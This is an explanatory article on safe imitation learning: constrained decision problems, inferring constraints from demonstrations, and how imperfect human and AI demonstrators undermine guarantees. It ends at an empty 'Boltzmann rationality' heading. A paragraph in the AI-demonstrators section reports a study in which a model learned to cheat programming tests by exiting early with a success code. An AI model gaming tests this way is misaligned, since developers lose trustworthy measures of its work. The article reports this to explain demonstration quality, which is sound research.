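# Imperfect demonstrations and the guarantees of safe imitation learning

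## Demonstrations, constraints and four kinds of guarantee

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns how to act by observing someone who already knows how. This is useful when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver balances speed, following distance, distance from the kerb and pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng were competent drivers, but they doubted that they could write down how much weight each factor should get. Recording a competent driver is much easier. Engineers have since trained robots, self-driving cars and language models on recorded behaviour.

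In safe imitation learning, the learner must also respect limits that nobody has written down for it, such as a speed limit or a minimum distance to other cars. Researchers have proved many theorems about when a learner can infer such limits from demonstrations, which are recordings of how a person or an AI system (the demonstrator) behaves. Any such theorem needs an assumption that links demonstrators' behaviour to their goals and to the limits on them. A common assumption is that each demonstrator acts optimally within the limits. Real demonstrators fall short of this, and how much that matters depends on what the theorem guarantees.

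### Decisions, rewards and constraints

The usual model of the problem is a Markov decision process. At each step an agent is in some state (the position and speed of its car and of the cars nearby) and takes an action (brake, accelerate, steer). It then receives a reward, a number that scores the step, and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run. The number of steps in a run is its horizon. Where the horizon is infinite, a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, keeps the total finite by shrinking later rewards. An agent with γ near 0 is short-sighted, and one with γ near 1 looks far ahead. The value of a policy π is its expected discounted total:

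G(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and E averages over the chance in the policy and in the world.

*Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations* (Gaurav, 2025) gives a small example with a delivery truck. The truck leaves a warehouse for one of three companies, A, B or C, and earns 5, 3 or 1 for the trip. It then loses 1 in fuel on the way to a second warehouse. With no discounting, the best plan is to visit company A, for a total of 4. If the truck weighs 300, 200 or 100 kg on the way to A, B or C, and may never weigh more than 200 kg, the best plan is to visit company B, for a total of 2.

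The rule about weight turns the truck's task into a constrained decision problem. In the general form that Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, use, each step brings n costs as well as a reward, and each cost has a threshold ξᵢ. Write Jᵢ(π) for the expected discounted total of cost i, which has the same form as G(π) with the cost in place of the reward. The problem is then:

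maximise G(π) over all policies π, subject to Jᵢ(π) ≤ ξᵢ for every i from 1 to n

A policy is safe, or feasible, if it meets every threshold, whatever reward it earns. F is the set of all safe policies.

"Safe" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, because each threshold limits only the average cost. In one of Gaurav's illustrations, three trajectories with an average cost of 3 satisfy a budget of 3, even though two of them exceed it. A hard constraint would require every trajectory to stay within the budget, and a probabilistic one would limit the share of trajectories that exceed it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the formula above also covers the hard case if the threshold is set to the lowest cost that any trajectory can have, usually zero.

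Constraints can also force the best policy to randomise. Suppose a risky route earns 1 and costs 1, a cautious route earns 0 and costs 0, and expected cost may be at most one half. The best safe policy then takes the risky route half the time. Without constraints, a decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a best policy that is deterministic. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy.

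### Feature expectations

Listing a policy's action probabilities for every state is unwieldy, and many proofs work with a shorter description. Choose d measurements of what happens in a step, such as the car's speed, whether it is in the middle lane and whether it has just hit something. These are the features, and fₜ is the list of their values at step t. The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals:

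f(π) = E[ f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + … ]

Each policy is then represented by a point in d-dimensional space. Abbeel and Ng introduced this idea because it lets a learner reason about a reward it does not know. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, then G(π) = w·f(π), and two policies with the same feature expectations have the same return for any w. Lindner and colleagues also treat costs as weighted sums of the features, so each constraint is a flat boundary with the policies that satisfy it on one side. With finitely many states and actions, this assumption about costs loses no generality, since the features can count visits to each state-action pair.

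If a learner chooses a policy at the start of each trajectory, π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, and follows it throughout, the mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average λf(π₁) + (1−λ)f(π₂). The proof that mixtures of safe demonstrations are safe uses this fact. In practice the learner has to estimate f(π) by averaging over recorded trajectories. The number of trajectories that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee requires grows a little faster than the number of features, and with the inverse square of the error the user will tolerate.

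### Three ways to learn from demonstrations

Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict what the demonstrator did in each state, then uses that model as the policy. Fine-tuning a language model on sample answers works this way. A small mistake can take the learner into states the demonstrator never visited, where its predictions are worse and further mistakes are likely. In the classical analysis, the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the horizon. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this growth can be linear if training uses the logarithmic loss and the demonstrator follows the same deterministic rule at every step. Cloning also does not recover the demonstrator's aims or limits, so a copied policy is hard to transfer to an environment that responds differently to the same actions.

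Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward and then trains a policy to maximise it. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) restates the original task, set by Ng and Russell in 2000, which is to find a reward function under which the observed policy is optimal. Optimality is therefore part of the definition. Many rewards will fit (a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal), so each method needs a rule for choosing among them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun, 2025) reviews the approach's current use for language models. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) trained a classifier to tell demonstrated answers from a model's own, using eight features such as helpfulness, harmlessness and length, and used its score as the reward.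 They began with a small model already fine-tuned on 4,000 demonstrations. Training on the inferred reward raised its win rate against the original model from 79.0% to 85.8%, excluding ties. The demonstrations came from another AI model, GPT-5.1, although the paper's title refers to imitating humans.

Constraint inference usually takes the reward as known and looks for prohibitions that would explain the behaviour. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a generic car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h, used on a road where the legal limit is 100. If drivers on that road want to arrive early and none of them exceeds 100, a speed limit explains their behaviour better than a preference for driving slowly. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) sorts most current methods into two families. Constrained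 inverse optimal control solves the equations that an optimal trajectory must satisfy to find the missing constraint. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning typically alternates between training a policy under the current guess at the constraint and revising that guess. Both families, and the paper's own hybrid of the two, assume that demonstrators obey the constraints and are at least locally optimal within them, meaning that no small permitted change would improve the result. Lindner and colleagues assume less, since their demonstrators may each have a different, unknown reward as long as they share the same constraints.

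Adding a learned penalty for bad behaviour to the reward can fail where a ban would work, as Liu and colleagues show with an example of two routes. The short route passes through a certain place and earns 10, the detour avoids it and earns 9, and the demonstrator always takes the detour. Either a ban on the place or a penalty of 1.1 for going there would explain this choice. If the detour's reward then drops to 8.8, a learner with the ban still takes the detour, but a learner with the penalty takes the short route, because it is worth 8.9 after the penalty.

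Lindner and colleagues prove the stronger result that, in some constrained problems, every reward that inverse reinforcement learning could return makes some unsafe policy optimal. In the example of the risky and cautious routes, the best safe policy splits its time evenly between them. A reward can make that split optimal only if it gives both routes the same value. Always taking the risky route is then optimal too, but it reaches twice the safety threshold.

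### Four promises

A guarantee of safe imitation can mean four different things. The simplest is that the learned policy is safe, meaning that it belongs to F. This guarantee concerns only costs, so a car that never moves may well satisfy it. In their driving simulations, Lindner and colleagues fell back on a controller that stops before the intersection and earns no reward when their optimiser found no policy it could certify.

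Another promise is that the learned policy earns nearly as much as the best safe policy. The shortfall is the regret against the best safe policy:

regret = (highest G(π) among all π in F) − G(learned policy)

Lindner and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the demonstrators, this regret goes to zero as demonstrations accumulate. Low regret is of little value unless the learned policy is also safe, because breaking a constraint often increases the return. In their gridworld experiments (simple navigation tasks on a grid), any return above that of the best safe policy indicated a constraint violation.

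Constraint inference can guarantee that any behaviour the learner marks as forbidden really is forbidden, so the inferred unsafe set lies inside the true one. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) proves this for a method that divides the space into cells and works out which must be unsafe, provided that no cell is partly safe and partly unsafe and that the method samples trajectories finely enough to register every cell they cross. The guarantee does not ensure that the learner finds every forbidden cell. A learner that marks nothing satisfies it, and a planner that avoids only the marked cells can still enter a forbidden one. This matters in practice because the marked region in the paper's experiments tended to be much smaller than the true one.

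Finally, a guarantee may be that the learner behaves nearly as the demonstrator does, whether the demonstrator is good or bad. Foster and colleagues bound how much less reward the learner earns than the demonstrator, whose policy is "not assumed to be optimal". Abbeel and Ng likewise suppose that the demonstrator is trying to maximise a reward "without necessarily succeeding". Their algorithm looks for a policy whose feature expectations lie within a small distance of the demonstrator's. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, the values of the two policies then differ by no more than that distance. The same bound holds for a cost of the same form, so a learner that closely copies the demonstrator is at worst slightly less safe, but it will be about as reckless if the demonstrator is reckless.

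### Exact optimality and the speed example

Let demonstrator k have a reward of their own, and let Gₖ be the value that policies have under it. The demonstration πₖ is exactly optimal if it meets two conditions:

πₖ is in F, and Gₖ(πₖ) ≥ Gₖ(π) for every π in F

The first condition is that the demonstrator is safe. The second is that the demonstrator is optimal, meaning that no other safe policy does better by the demonstrator's own standards. A demonstrator can easily meet the first condition without meeting the second. Proofs that the learner does nearly as well as the best safe policy have assumed exact optimality or a weaker version of it, and so have proofs that behaviour marked as forbidden really is forbidden. Other proofs show that the learner is safe, or that it stays close to the demonstrator, without assuming optimality in either form.

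A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Each driver on a road chooses an average speed x ≥ 0. The speed limit is 1, but the learner does not know this. Speed is the only feature and the only cost, so each policy is a point on a line, and the safe set F is the interval [0, 1]. The value of x rises with speed for fast drivers and falls for slow ones. An exactly optimal fast driver therefore chooses 1, the highest legal speed, and an exactly optimal slow driver chooses 0.

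Suppose a learner has observed one driver of each kind and knows that both are safe. It can conclude that every speed from 0 to 1 is safe, since each is a mixture of the two. It can also serve a new driver of either kind with no regret against the best safe policy, because the best safe speed is always 0 or 1 and it has seen both. If it knows that the driver at 1 likes speed and is exactly optimal, it can mark every speed above 1 as forbidden, because that driver would otherwise have gone faster. It can't rule out any speeds from the slow driver's choice, because there is no speed below 0. A faithful copy of either driver travels at that driver's speed, 1 or 0.

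If the fast driver instead drives at 0.9, the speeds from 0 to 0.9 are still certainly safe, and so is a copy of this driver. But a learner restricted to those speeds can no longer give a new fast driver the best legal speed, and a learner that still assumes the demonstrator is exactly optimal will mark the legal speeds between 0.9 and 1 as forbidden.

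## Why real demonstrators are not exactly optimal

An exactly optimal demonstrator would have to work out the best safe plan, carry it out without error, see the same situation that the learner's model describes, and pursue exactly what the model's reward measures. People fall short on all four requirements, and AI demonstrators fall short on most. Some of the resulting errors only lower the demonstrator's reward, but others violate a constraint, which makes the demonstrator unsafe as well as suboptimal.

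### Finding the best plan

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued that people lack the information and computing power that theories of rational choice assume they have. He proposed that people instead set a standard for what is good enough and take the first option that meets it. A commuter who chooses this way takes the first route they find that gets them to work on time, without looking for the fastest. Their driving may be safe, but a learner that assumes they are exactly optimal would infer that the faster roads are forbidden.

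Better computers would not remove the difficulty. When an agent can see the full state, an algorithm can find the best policy in time that grows polynomially with the number of states, but that number is often astronomical. Twenty cars that can each be in 1,000 positions have 10⁶⁰ possible arrangements. The problem is harder still when the agent sees only part of the state, as a driver does at a blind corner. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that the finite-horizon version is then PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Such problems almost certainly have no efficient algorithm. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that unlimited preparation would probably not help, because the agent would still face intractable calculations while acting. These results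 concern the worst case, and many tasks are easy to plan, such as Gaurav's delivery truck, which has only three options.

People fall short on easy tasks too, because they are still learning them. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) followed six people who controlled robots while watching a screen. At first they successfully handled about 180 to 400 items per hour of effective work, and five to seven weeks later they handled 790 to 1,030. Their early demonstrations therefore ran at about half their later speed or less.

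### Carrying out the plan

Many robot demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) measured how much operators differ. Six people, some of them thousands of miles away, used smartphones to control simulated robot arms while watching a video stream in a web browser. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. Each pair supplied 100 demonstrations per task, and Mandlekar and colleagues trained policies on each set. The table gives their results for simple behaviour cloning on two tasks, placing a drinks can in a bin and fitting a square nut onto a rod.

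| Operators | Can: average steps per demonstration | Can: success of cloned policy | Nut: average steps per demonstration | Nut: success of cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 143 | 83% | 185 | 59% |
| Adequate | 181 | 72% | 265 | 27% |
| Inexperienced | 304 | 57% | 357 | 22% |

Two people per group are too few to separate skill from personal style, but the inexperienced pair was the slowest on every task. A cloned policy with a memory of earlier steps performed better with the weaker data. On the can task, it succeeded 92% of the time after learning from the inexperienced pair and 99% of the time with the experienced pair's data. The gap was larger on the nut task, where the success rates were 39% and 66%.

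Whether a slow demonstration is suboptimal depends on the reward and how it is discounted. Mandlekar and colleagues defined a reward of 1 for completing the task. Without discounting, every successful run earns the same return, however slow or clumsy. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 304-step run is worth about a fifth as much as a 143-step run. By that standard, the experienced pair were not optimal either. A single proficient operator, who recorded a separate dataset, averaged 116 steps on the can task, and a 143-step run is worth about three quarters as much as a 116-step run.

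Learning algorithms have improved since 2021, but recent studies still find the same kinds of flaws in demonstrations and trace many of them to the equipment. In the Maniformer study, operators moved a simulated robot hand to a target 2 cm across, with different delays added to the controls. With no added delay, they took about 13 seconds on average. An extra 200 milliseconds raised this to 26 seconds, and an extra 800 milliseconds raised it to 62. Each condition had only ten trials, so the figures are rough, but the cause is clear enough. Operators who see the robot's movements late overshoot, wait and then correct.

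The layout of the controls also affects the operator's speed. In one task, the robot had to pick an item off the floor and place it on a table behind it. The median time was 35.7 seconds when the operator moved every part of the robot with hand controllers, and 16.7 seconds when software positioned the waist and the operator's headset steered the base and head.

Equipment can also make a demonstrator unsafe. An experienced operator used a robot to open a door under two kinds of control. In representative runs, the contact force peaked at 120.5 newtons when the robot held rigidly to the commanded positions and at 34.6 newtons when it yielded to contact. If the safety limit were 50 newtons, the same person with the same intention would have exceeded it only with the rigid controller.

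Developers can discard failed attempts, but many flaws remain in the successful ones. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) compares direct teleoperation with a system in which software assists the operator. Successful runs of direct teleoperation often included larger corrections, abrupt recoveries and incidental contacts. Policies trained on these runs generalised less reliably than those trained on assisted runs, even when both training sets held the same number of successes.

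*Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) notes that even BridgeData V2, a collection of more than 60,000 robot trajectories, contains suboptimal ones. *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025) proposes letting operators replace the hardest movements with ready-made motions, which they trigger by voice, by a button or from a menu in an augmented-reality display. The resulting demonstrations produced better policies. The proposal is based on the observation that when an interface makes a motion awkward to perform, the recorded motion tends to be awkward too.

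### What the demonstrator sees

A demonstration can look irrational when the demonstrator and the learner have different information. The Maniformer team placed a block outside the initial view of a robot's camera and had operators pick it up with the nearer arm. Some operators stood in the room, saw the block and reached straight for it. A policy trained on their demonstrations chose the correct arm in 50% of 30 trials, the same as guessing. Other operators saw only the camera's view but already knew where the block was, and the resulting policy was right 53% of the time. When the demonstrations instead began with the robot leaning over to look for the block, the resulting policy chose the correct arm every time.

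The operators in the room had a good reason for each choice, but the recordings left the reason out, so their choices look random. Leaning over to look creates the opposite problem, because a standard Markov decision process assumes that the agent sees the full state, including the position of the block. In such a model leaning over is a waste of time, although it was sensible for an operator who did not know where the block was. A constraint learner that assumed exact optimality might infer that reaching straight for the block was forbidden, because nobody did it.

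The picture on an operator's screen can cause the same mismatch. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) studies an interface that can draw a robot hand in different ways, while the policy always receives the same data. Operators rely on whatever cues the drawing offers. If the policy's data lacks those cues, demonstrations that were consistent given what the operator saw can appear inconsistent in the data.

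Sometimes only the recording is at fault. Two robots whose joint sensors have different zero points report different readings for the same pose. The Maniformer team reproduced this error by adding fixed offsets to the recorded joint angles in a task that involves handing over a test tube and inserting it into a rack. The operators' behaviour was the same in every case. Policies trained only on altered recordings succeeded in 20% to 27% of trials at the part of the task that requires precision, compared with 63% for a policy trained on the originals. Leaving a quarter of the recordings unaltered raised success to 67%.

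### Habits and unstated aims

Random errors tend to cancel out as demonstrations accumulate, but errors that demonstrators share do not. An experiment by the Maniformer team hints at this difference. The team trained four policies to move blocks, each on 100 demonstrations, with up to 80% of these replaced by runs that contained pauses and detours. The policies smoothed out more than half of the added jerkiness but kept about 90% of the added distance, and at the highest share of detours they took 29% longer to finish. The experiment covered only one task and one type of policy, so the percentages may not carry over to others.

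Shared errors matter more when they break a safety rule. In August 2023 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, live-streamed a drive with version 12 of the company's Full Self-Driving software. Tesla had trained this version on video from its customers' cars and had not programmed it to stop at stop signs. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that Ashok Elluswamy, the head of the Autopilot software team, cited Tesla's data and said that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. The article gives no sample size or definition of a stop, so the figure is hard to assess. If it is even roughly right, almost every human demonstration at a stop sign breaks the law.

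Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted. Even so, at one intersection during the drive, the car slowed without stopping and rolled over the painted line. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of statistics about the system, describes a network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". Selecting better drivers is a reasonable way to correct many faults, but it helps little with a rule that hardly anyone follows. In 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked Tesla for information about cases where the system may have broken traffic law when responding to signals, signs or lane markings. Such violations could have many causes besides copied habits.

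Speeding is better documented. In free-flowing traffic in 2024, 43% of cars exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads and 44% did so on motorways, according to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*. On single carriageways with the national speed limit, only 9% did. The department measures speeds away from junctions, hills, sharp bends and speed cameras, and warns that the figures do not describe the whole road network. They show how fast people drive when little slows them down, which a learner would need to know to infer a limit from drivers' choices. A learner observing a British motorway would see almost half the cars exceed the limit, whereas no driver does in Scobee and Sastry's speed-limit example.

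A speeding driver may be making a mistake or may value something else, such as saving time, more than compliance, and it is hard to tell which. The same doubt arises when behaviour is safe. People drive gently for the comfort of passengers, and operators get tired. In the Maniformer team's tests, operators worked for about 62 minutes with a flat screen before reporting discomfort, but for only 19 minutes with a virtual-reality headset. (These are averages over a handful of sessions, excluding the two shortest headset sessions, which the team treated as outliers.) An operator who starts to feel sick has a reason to hurry that no task reward includes.

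Unstated aims are a particular problem for constraint inference, because it usually takes the reward as known. If a driver takes a bend slowly to avoid disturbing a passenger, but the learner's assumed reward includes only travel time, the learner will infer that faster ways round the bend are forbidden.

### AI demonstrators

AI models now produce many of the demonstrations used to train other models. They make errors too, though not from fatigue or unsteady hands. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that a large teacher model is often not fully trained and occasionally makes mistakes. Human-written text adds typos and inconsistencies to the data.

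Sampling is another source of error. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and usually draws one at random according to these probabilities. If a wrong step in a calculation has a probability of 2%, the model will take it about once in fifty times, even if the correct step is far more probable. A setting called the temperature controls how evenly the model spreads its choices. Sriraman and colleagues raise it from 1 to 4 to create a noisy teacher for school mathematics problems.

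The best current models also make mistakes on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions in groups of four close variants, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants. For comparison, someone who gets each question right with an independent probability of 97% will get four in a row right 89% of the time. Given several attempts, all five models found a right answer in every group, so most of their errors look like lapses in abilities they have.

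These figures don't measure the error rate of a typical AI demonstrator, because Kelly and colleagues built each group of questions around one that at least one of five models had already got wrong at least once in four tries. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and much of the work developers use AI demonstrations for doesn't involve it. The study does show that a model capable of very hard tasks can still make mistakes on easy ones.

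Developers can filter out bad demonstrations if they have a reliable way to check them. In programming, they often run automatic tests and keep the solutions that pass, but a model can learn to cheat the tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training runs that were open to such cheating. The model learned tricks such as ending the test program early with a code that signals success. A filter based on the tests would keep transcripts that contain this trick, because they get full marks. The model may even be exactly optimal for its training reward, but it is still a bad demonstrator because that reward did not measure what the developers wanted.

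### Could the errors be optimal after all?

Many apparent errors make sense once the costs of avoiding them are counted. Thinking takes time and careful movement takes effort. A commuter who spent hours searching for a route that saved one minute would be making a worse decision than one who settled for a decent route. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths develop this idea in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), which explains many human biases as good uses of limited mental resources. On this view a demonstrator maximises an adjusted value:

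G̃(π) = G(π) − C(π)

Here G is the value the learner's model describes. C is the penalty for thinking, effort, discomfort and anything else the model leaves out. Exact optimality then refers to G̃ instead of G.

This account of behaviour is often right. For example, an operator who sees the robot with a delay is wise to pause and check before moving on. But the proofs require the learner to use the reward that the demonstrator actually maximised, and the learner knows at most G.

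In the speed example from the previous section, the limit is 1 and the fast driver travels at 0.9. Suppose that the task value of speed x is simply x, but that fast driving is tiring, which reduces the value to the driver by x²/1.8. The adjusted value, x − x²/1.8, is highest at 0.9, so the driver is exactly optimal for it. A learner that leaves out the tiredness still marks the legal speeds between 0.9 and 1 as forbidden. A learner that accounted for the tiredness would avoid this mistake, but it would learn nothing about where the limit lies above 0.9, because the driver would have chosen 0.9 with a limit of 1, a limit of 2 or no limit.

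Learning C from the demonstrations works only if the learner already knows a good deal about C's form. Any deterministic policy is optimal for a reward that gives 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for every other action, and some choice of C turns G into that reward. Saying that a demonstrator is optimal for some unknown reward therefore excludes no behaviour. Formal results show how hard it is to separate goals from errors.

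The hidden costs may not fit the model either. In a Markov decision process the reward depends on the current state and action, but an operator's fatigue depends on how long the session has lasted, and the effort of a movement depends on how much they have practised. Modelling the operators who at least doubled their speed within weeks would require a different C for each week. A learner could add fatigue and practice to the state, but only if someone has recorded them.

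Even a learner that recovered G̃ perfectly might serve its users badly by maximising it. A queasy operator would hurry, but a robot has no reason to because it does not get motion sickness. Drivers who roll through stop signs may be making a sensible trade-off by their own standards, but regulators required Tesla's system to stop.

The effort of thinking does not explain every error either. More reasoning should remove mistakes that come only from saving effort, but Kelly and colleagues found that it helped models far less with visual questions than with text and symbols. This suggests that many of the visual errors come from a limit on what the models can perceive.

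### Small errors over a long task

A demonstrator who is nearly always right at each step can still be very unlikely to complete a long task perfectly. Suppose that at each step there is a probability η, the noise rate, that a random disturbance replaces the action the demonstrator intended. If the disturbances are independent, the probability that none occurs in H steps is:

(1 − η)ᴴ ≈ e^(−ηH)

| Noise rate per step (η) | Clean runs over 100 steps | Clean runs over 1,000 steps | Clean runs over 10,000 steps |
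|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost none |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A demonstrator who is ten times more reliable can do a task only ten times longer with the same chance of a clean run. The experienced operators in Mandlekar and colleagues' study took an average of 143 steps to place the can. At a noise rate of 1%, about 24% of runs of that length would be clean. Many proofs assume that every demonstration is optimal, but the chance that ten of these runs would all be clean is below one in a million. Noise rates can be much higher. In one of Sriraman and colleagues' experiments, a teacher adds 31 numbers with a noise rate of 20%. If noise can affect each addition, only about one solution in 1,000 would be clean.

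Real errors are not independent. If an operator makes most of their mistakes on a few bad days, a larger share of their runs will be clean than the formula predicts. A disturbance may also produce the best action, or one that makes no difference to the result. In physical tasks, however, the formula can overestimate the share of clean runs. A steering wheel, for example, can be turned to any angle within a continuous range. If only one angle is best and the driver's hand varies smoothly around it, the probability of hitting that angle exactly is zero at every step.

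The table describes single runs, the form demonstrations take in Chou and colleagues' method. Other proofs treat a demonstration as a whole policy, which has to meet a stricter requirement. A policy is exactly optimal only if no other policy has a higher expected value, so any positive probability of an error that lowers the expected value makes it suboptimal. A demonstrator who would make such an error once in a million attempts is not exactly optimal, even if every recorded run was perfect.

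A demonstrator can fail this test and still be very good. If each error reduces the expected reward by at most c compared with acting optimally from that step on, the expected loss over the whole task is at most ηHc. Take a task of H = 1,000 steps with a noise rate of η = 0.1%, in which a perfect run gets a reward of 1 and c = 0.01. About 63% of runs will contain an error, but the demonstrator loses at most 0.01 on average, or 1% of the best possible value. If a single error can reduce the whole reward to zero, the same noise rate can lower the demonstrator's average reward by about 63%.

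## Ways to define "approximately optimal"

A proof about nearly optimal demonstrators needs a numerical measure of how far each one falls short of optimal. Researchers have used at least five. The same demonstrator can be nearly optimal by one measure and far from optimal by another, and most of the measures depend on arbitrary choices such as the units of the reward.

The speed example makes the definitions easy to compare. The limit is 1, the fast driver travels at 0.9, and the value of speed x is again x, so the best safe speed is worth 1.

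### Value gap and slack factor

The value gap is the reward a demonstrator loses compared with the best safe policy. A policy π has a value gap of at most ε if:

π is in F, and G(π) ≥ (highest G among all policies in F) − ε

The driver at 0.9 has a gap of 0.1. The definition must require π to be in F, because the inequality does not imply it. A driver at 1.2 breaks the limit but earns 1.2, more than any safe driver, so it satisfies the inequality for every ε.

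Because ε is a single total, demonstrators with the same ε can lose value in different ways. A gap of 0.1 could come from driving slightly slowly on every trip or from failing to arrive on one trip in ten. A small ε also doesn't imply that the demonstrator behaves like the best policy, since two very different routes can take almost the same time. The size of ε depends on the units of value. Switching from pounds to pence multiplies it by 100, but adding a constant to the value of every policy doesn't change it.

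The slack factor expresses the shortfall as a proportion. Chou and colleagues use it in their 2018 method for working out which cells are unsafe. "Cost" here means whatever the demonstrator is trying to minimise, such as travel time, and not the safety costs Jᵢ. A trajectory τ has a slack factor of at most s if it satisfies every constraint and:

cost(τ) ≤ (1 + s) × (lowest cost of any safe trajectory)

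On a road of length 1, a trip at speed x takes time 1/x. The best safe trip takes 1 and the driver at speed 0.9 takes 1.11, so s is 0.11. Chou and colleagues assumed the same slack when they tested their method on people steering a simulated car. They treated any trajectory whose cost was less than 90% of a demonstration's as certainly unsafe, which is right if s is at most 0.11.

The slack factor s is a proportion, so it is the same in minutes as in seconds, but it changes when a constant is added to every cost, even though the driver's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the trip also includes a walk to the car that adds 9 to the total whichever way the person drives. The best total is now 10, the driver's total is 10.11, and s falls from 0.11 to 0.011. Subtracting 0.9 from every original cost instead raises s to 1.11. Subtracting 1 makes the best cost zero, and then no value of s is large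 enough for the driver at 0.9. If the best cost is negative, any s above zero excludes even the best driver, because multiplying a negative cost by 1 + s makes it lower still.

The constant is often arbitrary in practice. An analyst turns a reward into a cost by subtracting it from some number, and the choice of that number determines s. Applying one slack factor to many tasks also allows larger losses on longer tasks. With s = 0.11, a driver can lose 40 seconds on a six-minute trip and almost seven minutes on an hour-long one.

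### Local optimality and the KKT conditions

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) point out in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* that it can be unreasonable to expect people to come close to the best trajectory overall. They assume only that demonstrations are close to a local optimum, where no small permitted change lowers the cost.

The standard test for this is a set of equations and inequalities called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. It helps to picture the demonstrator's objective as a force pushing towards lower cost, and each constraint as a wall that can push back. The strength of each wall's push is a number called its multiplier, λ. The conditions are:

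- Feasibility: the trajectory does not cross any wall.
- Non-negative multipliers: walls can push but not pull.
- Complementary slackness: a wall that the trajectory does not touch exerts no force.
- Stationarity: the forces cancel out, so to a first approximation no small permitted change lowers the cost.

Constraints that must hold with equality, such as the laws of motion, are more like rails and can push either way.

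For the fast driver, the cost to minimise is −x, and the conditions become:

x ≤ 1,  λ ≥ 0,  λ(x − 1) = 0,  −1 + λ = 0

At the limit, λ = 1 satisfies all the conditions. At 0.9 no multiplier does, because stationarity requires λ = 1 and complementary slackness requires λ = 0. The residual measures how badly the conditions fail. Chou and colleagues' 2020 method adds the absolute errors in stationarity and complementary slackness, and chooses the multipliers that minimize the sum. For the driver at 0.9, the sum is |λ − 1| + 0.1λ, which is smallest at λ = 1, so the residual is 0.1.

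Enforcing complementary slackness exactly is a small change to the method, but it gives a very different number. λ must then be 0 for any driver below the limit, so the stationarity error is 1 at both 0.9 and 0.999. At the limit itself, the error drops to zero. Dutta, Deb and colleagues (2013), in *Approximate KKT points and a proximity measure for termination*, describe this jump as a general feature of the KKT conditions and trace it to complementary slackness. Points arbitrarily close to an optimum can violate the conditions by a large amount.

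The jump affects any demonstrator who keeps slightly away from a constraint. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger, 2025) studies methods that infer a demonstrator's objective when the constraints are known. If measurement noise varies smoothly, a recorded trajectory has zero probability of touching a constraint exactly. Enforcing complementary slackness then sets every multiplier to zero, and the method proceeds as if there were no constraints. The paper instead replaces each constraint with a penalty for crossing it, smoothed so that it also acts near the boundary. Other work, including *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), still assumes that the conditions hold exactly.

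A small residual does not guarantee a small loss. Suppose the speed limit is 100 and each unit of speed is worth 0.01. A driver who stands still loses the whole available value of 1, but the residual is only 0.01, because the slope is 0.01 everywhere and stationarity almost holds. The conditions can even hold exactly at the worst point. If a driver values speed x at (x − ½)², the slope is zero at ½, so the worst possible speed passes the test with λ = 0. This second failure cannot happen when the problem is convex, which means roughly that the objective is bowl-shaped and any mixture of permitted choices is also permitted. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011), in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, work with convex problems, where meeting the conditions exactly guarantees a global optimum under mild assumptions.

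### Boltzmann rationality

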